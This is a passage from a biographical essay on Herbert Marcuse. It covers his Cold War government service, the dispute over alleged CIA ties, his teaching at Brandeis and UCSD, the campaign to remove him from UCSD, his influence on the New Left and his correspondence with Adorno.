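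His subject gradually changed from Germany to communism. In the summer of 1949 he put together a long report, "The Potentials of World Communism". Its introduction, which Laudani printed at the end of his volume, rejected the account of the communist threat given by advocates of rearmament. By 1951 the department regarded him as a leading authority on communism, according to Müller's *Krieger und Gelehrte* (2010), a history of Marcuse and his OSS friends in the Cold War. He headed the department's Committee on World Communism and recommended that the United States engage with reformers and dissidents in the Soviet bloc.

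Meanwhile the government was investigating him. The FBI first checked him in April 1943, when four confidential sources spoke well of him. Its report also cited a Los Angeles librarian who had seen Marcuse and other German scholars looking at books on Marxism and thought they "appeared suspicious". J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, ended the inquiry a month later. In August 1950 he ordered a full loyalty investigation, and the librarian's story came up again. Investigators now treated Marcuse's ties to Neumann, Horkheimer and Pollock, whom he had named as references in 1942, as reasons to distrust him. One witness told the FBI that anything Marcuse learned would reach Horkheimer and Pollock, because his first loyalty was to the Institute. By the end of 1952 the investigators had cleared him.

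Scholars disagree about how much these years mattered. Makin-Waite thinks the work became less and less useful to Marcuse and his employers, and had no influence on policy. Marcuse encouraged this view when he told Horkheimer in 1946 that only what he wrote outside office hours counted. Müller argues in *Krieger und Gelehrte* that the official work became the basis of Marcuse's later books, and that in the long run such research helped officials who favoured better relations with Moscow. Müller worked through the State Department's archives as well as Marcuse's papers, and his account better explains why Marcuse went on studying the Soviet Union after leaving government.

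### Columbia, Harvard and *Soviet Marxism*

Sophie died in 1951. Horkheimer, who was rebuilding the Institute in Frankfurt, had more or less told Marcuse that he could not expect a salary there. Marcuse instead took a fellowship at Columbia's Russian Institute, where he had lectured in 1948, and then went to Harvard. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for much of this research. Müller found that the foundation supported unorthodox scholars working on politically sensitive subjects only when people in its network vouched for them, and Marcuse had met several such people in the OSS.

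The result was *Soviet Marxism* (1958), in which Marcuse tried to understand Soviet doctrine from within and to relate its changes to the country's development. He argued that the Soviet Union was not socialist in Marx's sense and that its ruling bureaucracy oppressed workers and peasants, but he did not think the bureaucracy had become a new exploiting class. He was fairly optimistic about Nikita Khrushchev's reforms after Stalin's death. He also denied that the Soviet leaders were set on conquering the world, arguing that their commitment to "socialism in one country" inclined them towards coexistence with the West.

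### Rockhill's case

Gabriel Rockhill, a philosopher at Villanova University, gave the longest chapter of *Who Paid the Pipers of Western Marxism?* (2025) to Marcuse. He argues that American officials and foundations cultivated a "compatible" left, whose members used Marxist language but opposed the Soviet Union and posed no danger to capitalism. In *An Insider Critique of the Imperial Theory Industry* (2025), he told Yates that these intellectuals made their own choices within a system that rewarded anti-communism and punished pro-communist views. He rejects the idea that the CIA controlled them like puppets.

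Rockhill does not accept antifascism as a sufficient explanation for Marcuse's government service, because it was long and most of it came after Hitler's defeat. Marcuse was officially on leave from the State Department until September 1953, more than a year after he began university research. Rockhill says Marcuse was continuing his intelligence work "under academic cover". His job description required him to produce intelligence reports with the CIA and other agencies. Rockhill also cites Müller's discovery that Marcuse helped draft at least two national estimates, which were among the government's most authoritative intelligence reports.

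These connections continued in his academic work. According to Rockhill, Marcuse was the leading intellectual in the Rockefeller Foundation's Marxism-Leninism Project, which existed to promote Western Marxism against the Soviet kind. Marcuse worked on it with his close friend Philip Mosely, a longtime CIA adviser. Rockhill counts at least three of the six people Marcuse chiefly thanked in *Soviet Marxism* as major CIA collaborators.

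Rockhill's most striking document is a 1952 government paper, which he reprints in full. Schwarz (2026), who defends Rockhill's book in *Attacks on Communist Ideology Using Marxist Terminology*, attributes the paper to the Psychological Strategy Board, which planned propaganda and reported to the National Security Council. The officials who wrote it recommended attacking communism and defending Western society in Marxist terms. They noted that suitable books already existed but needed reviews and wider distribution, and that the government could encourage foreign authors to write more. Schwarz adds that Marcuse worked directly for the board as head of the Committee on World Communism, and so helped develop the campaign he later benefited from.

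Rockhill also objects to Marcuse's politics, apart from any question of funding. Marcuse wanted socialist countries to decentralize power and give it to the whole population. Rockhill replies that a country doing this while under attack from stronger capitalist states would bring about its own defeat. He concludes that Marcuse, despite his later radicalism, "remained an anticommunist until the end".

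### The CIA accusation

Marcuse had faced a cruder version of this charge in his lifetime. In February 1969 the Progressive Labor Party, an American Maoist group, published an article called "Marcuse: Cop-out or Cop?", which portrayed him as a CIA agent. That June he tried to lecture at the Eliseo theatre in Rome. Daniel Cohn-Bendit, the best-known leader of the Paris student revolt of May 1968, repeatedly interrupted him and, in Makin-Waite's account, shouted, "Herbert, tell us why the CIA pays you?" Cohn-Bendit later denied that he had mentioned the CIA and tried to make peace with Marcuse.

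When radicals asked Marcuse about the OSS, he answered that the war had been against fascism and that he had no reason to be ashamed of helping. Greene and Fluss (2026) quote this reply in *Theory Betrayed*, the longest response to Rockhill. The reply defends his work up to 1945 well, but it leaves out the six years he then spent at the State Department. Rockhill calls Marcuse's interviews on the subject "disingenuous", which is a fair complaint about this omission.

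The dates rule out the simplest form of the accusation. The OSS closed two years before the CIA opened, and Marcuse joined the State Department in between. As Matt McManus points out in Damage's *Western Marxism Through the Looking Glass*, even Rockhill concedes that Marcuse was "never overtly employed by the CIA". But Marcuse did work with the agency. The CIA set up an Office of National Estimates in late 1950, according to its *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, and the State Department's researchers contributed to such estimates as part of their normal duties. Greene and Fluss accept that nobody studying the Soviet bloc for the government could have avoided working with intelligence officers.

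Rockhill's suggestions of a more secret connection are much weaker. He revives a claim by the writer L. L. Mathias that Marcuse worked with Reinhard Gehlen, a general who had run Nazi intelligence on the eastern front and later worked for the Americans. Rockhill argues that both men worked against communism and knew some of the same officials, so it "seems unlikely" that their paths never crossed. McManus objects that this is speculation, and even a proven meeting would not show that Marcuse was an agent.

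Greene and Fluss think the FBI file settles whether Marcuse was a CIA asset. The FBI began systematic surveillance of him in May 1966, and that year Hoover described him as a Marxist who could influence others against the national interest in an emergency. They doubt that the CIA would have told the FBI nothing about one of its own assets. The file makes a protected secret role in the 1960s less likely, but it cannot prove that he had no ties to the CIA, since the FBI had also investigated him in 1950, when he was writing intelligence reports for the government.

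### Service to Cold War policy

Marcuse's State Department work served American policy in the Cold War. His employers wanted to understand communist parties and governments in order to weaken them. Greene and Fluss acknowledge that he took part in an anti-communist research campaign, but say he was on the left of the department and was not a hawk. His 1949 report supports that description, because it questioned the threat on which the case for a military build-up depended.

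We learn less about Marcuse himself from the 1952 paper that Rockhill cites. Truman created the Psychological Strategy Board only in April 1951, and Marcuse left Washington for Columbia within about a year. Greene and Fluss, who call the paper a CIA document, date it to May 1952, when Marcuse was already on leave. They point out that nobody knows whether he saw it. He may have advised the board in 1951, as Schwarz maintains, but the paper does not show that he helped design the campaign it describes.

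Greene and Fluss also accuse Rockhill of a double standard, since Sweezy and Baran worked for the OSS too and Monthly Review Press publishes Rockhill. The comparison is fair for the war years, but it does not excuse what Marcuse did afterwards, and Rockhill explicitly distinguishes short wartime service from a longer government career.

### Funding and conclusions

It is hard to know whether Marcuse would have written something different without this money, but he had philosophical objections to Soviet Marxism before he worked for the government. Greene and Fluss trace them to his essays on phenomenology and his two books on Hegel, all published before he went to Washington. Paterson (2026), in *Follow The Money*, goes back further, to Lukács, Korsch and the Italian communist Antonio Gramsci, who were already criticizing a mechanical version of Marxism in the 1920s. The CIA could promote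 such ideas but did not invent them, and Rockhill does not say that it invented them.

Paterson also doubts that American institutions shut out pro-Soviet Marxists as consistently as Rockhill suggests. Baran and the economist Ronald Meek openly praised Stalin and still held fairly secure university posts, although officials harassed Baran for his politics. *The Comfort of Conspiracy* (2026), a Marxist review in Cosmonaut, objects more broadly that Rockhill has substituted a conspiracy of institutions for an analysis of class, though it accepts that he has documented official support for the Frankfurt School.

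The content of *Soviet Marxism* only partly supports Marcuse's defenders. He contradicted the standard Cold War picture of an expansionist Soviet Union that could not change, so he was plainly not writing to order. But Müller shows that liberal officials and foundation officers wanted such studies, because they hoped for gradual change in the Soviet bloc and needed to know where it might come from. He describes the book as a reworking of Marcuse's State Department research programme, with a perspective that came partly from psychological warfare, the government's term for fighting an opponent by non-military means. Marcuse could therefore reach his own conclusions and still be useful to the people who paid him. The funding probably affected his choice of subject more than what he said about it.

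Marcuse did not give his sponsors a defence of the West either. After reading the manuscript of *One-Dimensional Man*, Baran complained to Sweezy that Marcuse now treated everything as "Dreck" (rubbish), including both monopoly capitalism and the Soviet Union. He objected that Marcuse could find no social force capable of bringing about a better world, and feared that intellectuals who refused everything would soon withdraw from politics altogether. Baran, who had served in the OSS himself, did not raise Marcuse's government work in the letter, which Greene and Fluss quote at length.

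## Brandeis, San Diego and the New Left

### Brandeis, 1954–1965

Marcuse spoke out on politics more and more during his years at Brandeis, a young, Jewish-sponsored university near Boston, although Baran had feared he would withdraw. The historian Stephen Whitfield describes this period in an essay in Jay (2023), *Utopía y dialéctica*. Marcuse had gone to Brandeis without enthusiasm. He still wanted to work in Frankfurt, and in June 1954 he assured Horkheimer that he could get out of the new job at any time. The sociologist Philip Rieff, who was editing Freud's papers and had Marcuse as a lodger, persuaded Brandeis's president, Abram Sachar, to make Marcuse a full professor. It was his first full-time teaching post, and he was 56.

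Marcuse taught politics and the history of ideas, with courses on Greek philosophy, Marxist theory and what he called the welfare and warfare state. Former students remember crowded rooms and a formal, demanding lecturer. At his farewell party he said the only power he believed in inside a classroom was the faculty's.

His early political statements were cautious. When Hungarians rose against Soviet rule in 1956, he warned a campus meeting that counter-revolutionaries might be taking over the revolt. His colleagues Irving Howe and Lewis Coser, who edited the socialist magazine *Dissent*, were furious that he could hesitate while people were dying for their freedom. In 1961 he condemned the American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, in what Whitfield considers his first major public attack on American foreign policy, but he only asked students to tell the president how they felt. By February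 1965 he was telling an audience of about half the student body that the bombing of North Vietnam was suicidal and mad.

In September 1964 Marcuse told Sachar and the dean, Leonard Levy, that the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) had made him an offer. Levy could not match the salary. Marcuse, who was 66, also wanted a contract for three more years, but Brandeis professors had to retire at 68 and Sachar refused to make an exception. Students believed that the university had dismissed him, and one of them still maintains that he was "in effect, fired" (Weisberg (2024), in *Letter to the Editor*) because Brandeis would not match a modest pay rise. Whitfield, who worked from the letters of 1964, rejects this, but he also thinks that Marcuse's politics had made Sachar less eager to keep him. The two accounts therefore differ mainly over whether Brandeis's refusal to bargain amounted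 to firing him.

### San Diego and his students

UCSD gave Marcuse a renewable three-year "post-retirement" appointment. He started in July 1965 on a new campus where scientists dominated and many researchers had military contracts. His undergraduate course "The Present Age" drew 200 to 300 students. According to the San Diego Reader's *Angel of the Apocalypse*, he never assigned his own books and taught a course on Marx only once, when students pressed him. He also discouraged graduate students from writing theses on Marx. One of them, Ron Perrin, thought Marcuse was worried about their job prospects.

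William Leiss and Erica Sherover followed Marcuse from Brandeis as teaching assistants. Leiss later wrote *The Domination of Nature* (1972). He and Feenberg, another of Marcuse's doctoral students, did the most to develop Marcuse's critique of technology. Ronald Aronson, who took his doctorate at Brandeis, became an authority on Sartre.

Marcuse called Angela Davis the best student he had ever had. She entered Brandeis in 1961 to study French literature, read *Eros and Civilization*, and later persuaded Marcuse to teach her Hegel in a tutorial. On his advice she went to Frankfurt to work with Adorno. She found Adorno discouraging; he told her that her wish to work in radical movements was like a media scholar deciding to become a radio technician. She returned to the United States and continued her studies with Marcuse in San Diego, where she led a student campaign to name a new college after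 the revolutionaries Patrice Lumumba and Emiliano Zapata. Marcuse joined one of the campaign's demonstrations. In June 1970 the University of California's governing board declined to renew her teaching post in Los Angeles. That August the FBI put her on its most wanted list in connection with an armed attack on a courthouse, and a jury later acquitted her of all charges. She has often credited Marcuse with teaching her that she did not have to choose between scholarship and political work, saying in a television interview quoted in the San Diego Reader's *Bourgeois Marxist* that he had shown her it was possible to be "an academic, an activist, a scholar, and a revolutionary".

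### The campaign to remove him

Marcuse drew little notice in San Diego until the spring of 1968. That May he visited Rudi Dutschke, a West German student leader, who was in a Berlin hospital after a gunman shot him in the head. A German newspaper then reported, citing an unnamed source, that Marcuse had offered Dutschke a teaching post. Marcuse said he had only suggested a visit. On 11 June the *San Diego Union* demanded an investigation of him in an editorial headed "This Is an Order!" On 1 July he received a death threat signed "Ku Klux Klan", and he and his wife left town for a time. That autumn his students guarded the door while he lectured.

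The American Legion, a veterans' organisation, led the local campaign. In July George Fisher, the commander of its Post 6, wrote to UCSD's new chancellor, the psychologist William McGill, urging him not to renew Marcuse's appointment and offering to raise money to buy out the current contract. The press had the letter before McGill did. In *Statement by McGill on letter from American Legion on Marcuse*, McGill (1968) said he knew only what the morning paper had reported. McGill replied to Fisher that the university would honour its commitment for 1968–69. In August the Legion's 32 posts in the county offered $20,000 for the contract, two days after the faculty had voted 109 to 3 to support Marcuse against attempts to silence him.

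The regents, who govern the University of California, could no longer decide directly whether to keep Marcuse. In May 1968 they had given up their power over post-retirement appointments, at the suggestion of professors who wanted to protect the chemist Linus Pauling, another critic of the war. The decision fell to McGill, who expected an uproar in the city if Marcuse stayed and on campus if he did not.

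McGill had a secret faculty committee collect written opinions on Marcuse from 24 scholars in America and Europe. On 16 February 1969 he announced the reappointment, calling Marcuse "clearly one of the leading philosophers in the world today" (McGill, 1969, *Chancellor McGill announces reappointment of Marcuse*). His 1982 memoir is much less admiring. In it he recalled that professional philosophers had not rated Marcuse especially highly, that sociologists and political theorists had thought better of him, and that the committee valued him chiefly as a teacher. McGill wrote the announcement to defend his decision against hostile politicians, so the memoir is probably closer to what the committee found.

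McGill reappointed Marcuse for one year only. In the same announcement he ended, from June 1970, all existing commitments to professors over retirement age. He cited shrinking budgets and the unusual number of such posts at UCSD, but said that the lack of a clear policy had also caused many of the difficulties "in the Marcuse case". Anderson (1993), in *An Improbable Venture*, a history of the university, concludes that McGill "technically reappointed the controversial professor while denying him a job".

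Governor Ronald Reagan, who presided over the regents, angrily attacked the decision when the board met in Berkeley later that week and suggested that the regents take back the power to make such appointments. The regents let the decision stand but recorded that a substantial number of them "strongly disapproved". McGill, who had told students that he would resign if the regents overruled him, signed the contract at once. Within weeks Edwin Pauley, an oil magnate on the board, proposed that the regents appoint all professors themselves. In *A Little Balance*, a March 1969 report for the *Harvard Crimson*, Fallows quotes Reagan as saying it was time to "put a little balance back into the picture". The chancellors' protests delayed a vote.

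Marcuse's last contract ran out in June 1970, a month before he turned 72. The Legion never got him dismissed, but he had to retire under a rule that grew out of the dispute it had started. His supporters had seen this coming. In an appeal from the period, in Lawrence (2016), they complained that the administration kept rejecting the Legion's demand on grounds of academic freedom while leaving open the possibility of dismissing him for his age. The university let him keep his office, and he continued to supervise doctoral students and sometimes taught small seminars.

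### Outsiders, refusal and tolerance

The ideas radicals took from Marcuse follow from his view that prosperity had reconciled workers to the system, so opposition would have to come from people with less of a stake in it. At the end of *One-Dimensional Man* he looked to "the outcasts and outsiders", the persecuted and the unemployed. With the civil rights demonstrations in mind, he wrote that their refusal "to play the game" may be the beginning of the end of a period (quoted in Transcend's *Marcuse Today*). He later looked also to radical students, the black poor of the cities, the Vietnamese National Liberation Front and the Cuban revolutionaries.

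Marcuse called what these groups had in common the "Great Refusal". He meant that they rejected the whole way of life the system rewards, including the needs it creates in people, as well as particular policies. The idea gave students a role in history that older Marxists had reserved for factory workers. It did not explain how groups that otherwise had so little in common, and had no control over production, could change a society.

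Marcuse dedicated his most disputed essay, "Repressive Tolerance" (1965), to his students at Brandeis. In it he challenged the case for free speech made by liberals such as John Stuart Mill, who held that people are more likely to find the truth if they hear every side. Marcuse replied that this is true only where people can judge for themselves. When governments and large companies control most of what the public hears, he argued, people absorb the official view before any debate begins, so a neutral rule that lets everyone speak helps whoever is already in power. He concluded that tolerance would have to take sides to serve freedom. It would withdraw freedom of speech and assembly from groups that promote aggression, rearmament, chauvinism or discrimination, and from those that oppose the extension of public services, social security and medical care.

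Marcuse was thinking of the Weimar Republic, which had tolerated the Nazis until they were strong enough to destroy it. Whitfield points out that his list of forbidden causes ended in "etc.", so nobody could tell where the ban would stop. It was also unclear who would enforce it. Marcuse answered that anyone who had learned to think rationally and independently could decide what to ban, but by his own account advanced societies produced few such people and did not put them in charge. In a later interview in San Diego he gave narrower examples: advocates of lynching, antisemitism and aggression. A ban limited to these is easier to defend than the one in the essay, which would also silence ordinary opponents of the welfare state.

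Marcuse did not apply this principle in his own classes, and he debated supporters of the Vietnam War in public. His job came to depend on the kind of toleration he had criticized. McGill found his work "ponderous", and Walter Munk, the head of the faculty senate, thought him dull and autocratic, but Anderson shows that both men were determined to protect Marcuse's academic freedom.

### The "father of the New Left"

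By June 1968 journalists around the world were calling Marcuse the "Father of the New Left". The *San Diego Union* called him the "guru" of the revolutionary left, and Reagan asked how anyone could stop the riots with such a man on a California campus. Pope Paul VI condemned him by name in 1969, along with Freud, for encouraging sexual licence. The 1776 Commission, which President Trump set up to promote "patriotic education", still named him in its 2021 report. Some of his friends used similar language, and when he died his department called him "the intellectual leader of the New Left" in the statement issued with Allison (1979), *Personal statement from Henry Allison regarding the death of Herbert Marcuse*.

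Marcuse answered that the students had not waited for his books before they acted, and joked that "grandfather" would suit him better. The dates support him. Students for a Democratic Society, the main organisation of the American New Left, published its founding manifesto, the Port Huron Statement, in 1962, two years before *One-Dimensional Man*. The German translation of the book did not appear until 1967. Americans bought more than 100,000 copies in under five years, according to Whitfield's *Refusing Marcuse* (Dissent, 2014), and it appeared in sixteen other languages. Those sales came too late to have started the movement, but they show that he had a very large readership at its height.

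Participants remember Marcuse's influence differently. John Burke, a graduate student at San Diego, told the San Diego Reader that Marcuse "was not a major influence in student organizing". Marcuse gave students advice when they asked for it, but in Burke's view they needed no incitement. Leiss led the Students of the Independent Left, a group of about a hundred, and described it as "the Marcuse organization" because its members aimed to be as undogmatic as Marcuse. Susan Gefter, who studied with him at Brandeis, doubted that she had understood his lectures, yet they inspired her to register black voters in South Carolina. In 2008 Cohn-Bendit told Whitfield, "We read too much Marcuse", and said they should have been reading Hannah Arendt. His remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that newspapers had invented Marcuse's influence.

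Marcuse's public appearances look more like those of a famous visiting speaker than of a man directing a movement. In 1967 the Free University of Berlin had to give him its largest lecture hall. Students in Rome carried placards for "Marx, Mao and Marcuse", and in Paris he met North Vietnam's chief negotiator. Back in San Diego in May 1968, he told an audience that the French revolt had begun "quite innocently" with demands for university reform (Marcuse, 2021, *Herbert Marcuse and the Student Revolts of 1968*). Leslie's *Introduction to Adorno/Marcuse Correspondence* records that he was in Europe when his own campus went on strike a year later.

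Critics on the left worried more about his theory than his power. Whitfield finds it "rather unsavory" that Marcuse told people they were trapped in false satisfactions that he was clever enough to see through. He also thinks Marcuse lost his following because he attacked liberal democracy when most of the left wanted to strengthen it, and because he did not foresee how strongly the right would react to the 1960s. In *Refusing Whitfield and Rethinking Marcuse*, the philosopher Arnold Farr says Whitfield's article contains "egregious errors". Max Lerner, a Brandeis colleague, praised *Eros and Civilization* in his newspaper column but thought Marcuse was weakest on how to reach the society he imagined.

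The charge of elitism is partly fair, since Marcuse did claim to know people's real needs better than they did. He tried to answer it by saying that people must ultimately decide for themselves what they need, once they are free enough. This reasoning is circular, because people must be free in order to want freedom, and he hoped that outsiders would break the circle.

### The letters to Adorno

On 31 January 1969, students led by Hans-Jürgen Krahl occupied a room in the Institute in Frankfurt and ignored three requests to leave. Adorno and his fellow directors, Marcuse's old colleagues, called the police and had the students arrested. Marcuse then had to say what kind of action he supported. *Correspondence on the German Student Movement* contains the letters he and Adorno exchanged from February to August. Adorno had invited him to Frankfurt, but in April Marcuse refused to come unless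 he could also talk with the students. He wrote that if he had to choose between the police and left-wing students, he would side with the students unless they seriously threatened someone with violence. He reminded Adorno that they had both influenced these young people.

Adorno and Marcuse agreed that theory could not be turned directly into action, but they disagreed about whether any useful action was open to them. Adorno wrote that they had both endured the years of the murder of the Jews without acting, because action was blocked, and that it was blocked again. Marcuse replied that it was not, since a democracy grants rights that fascism had denied them. But he thought parliaments would never permit fundamental change, so he defended civil disobedience and, in some situations, occupying buildings and disrupting lectures. He would call the police himself if there were a real danger of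 injury or of damage to facilities needed for teaching. Adorno answered that he had faced exactly that danger. Their disagreement was therefore partly about what had happened on one afternoon, which Marcuse knew only from reports and from a student who had been there.

They also quarrelled over Habermas's phrase "left fascism". Adorno thought it described students who shouted speakers down, sneered at professors and valued action for its own sake. Marcuse called it a contradiction in terms, because the left could not turn into the right without changing its aims and its social base. This did not really answer Adorno, who was objecting to the students' behaviour, not their aims.

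Vietnam divided Marcuse and Adorno more deeply. Adorno held that anyone who protested against American napalm should also protest against torture by the Vietcong. Marcuse found it inhuman to demand this of people protesting against imperialism, and said that as a principle the demand excused the aggressor. A peasant who shoots the landlord who has tortured him, he wrote, is not doing the same thing as a landlord who shoots rebels. The moral distinction is real, but it does not cover the torture of prisoners, which was Adorno's point.

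Marcuse claimed less for the students than his reputation suggests. He told Adorno that the situation was "not even a pre-revolutionary one" and that he had never called the student movement revolutionary in itself. He saw it as the strongest catalyst, perhaps the only one, for the collapse of the existing system from within. He had publicly opposed the slogan "destroy the university" as suicidal, because universities were among the few places where radicals could still think and speak. In his last letter, which his secretary typed on 6 August 1969, the day he died, Adorno conceded that the students had interrupted the "smooth transition to the totally administered world", though he still saw a streak of madness in them.

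### After 1970

In 1970 Marcuse told Perrin that the late 1960s had been "the heroic age" and that such things happen once in a lifetime. He spent much of the following decade explaining what had gone wrong. In *Counterrevolution and Revolt* (1972) he argued that governments and businesses were organizing against a revolution that had not happened, and he advised radicals to work inside existing institutions while opposing them. He criticized activists who ritually repeated Marxist slogans or despised intellectual work. In a 1975 lecture, "The Failure of the New Left?", he blamed much of the movement's decline on repression, but also on its splits, arrogance and failure to build lasting organizations. In 1977, when the Red Army Faction, a West German terrorist group, was kidnapping and killing officials and businessmen, he wrote in *Die Zeit* that murder must not be a political weapon.

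He placed more hope in the women's movement, on which he lectured at Stanford in 1974, and later in environmental protest. In the spring of 1979 he gave a memorial lecture on Adorno at UCSD, and in mid-May he left for Germany. Allison wrote that Marcuse fell ill before he could begin his lectures there, but Marcuse seems to have spoken at the Römerberg Talks, a public forum in Frankfurt, before his stroke. He died in Starnberg, near Munich, on 29 July 1979.
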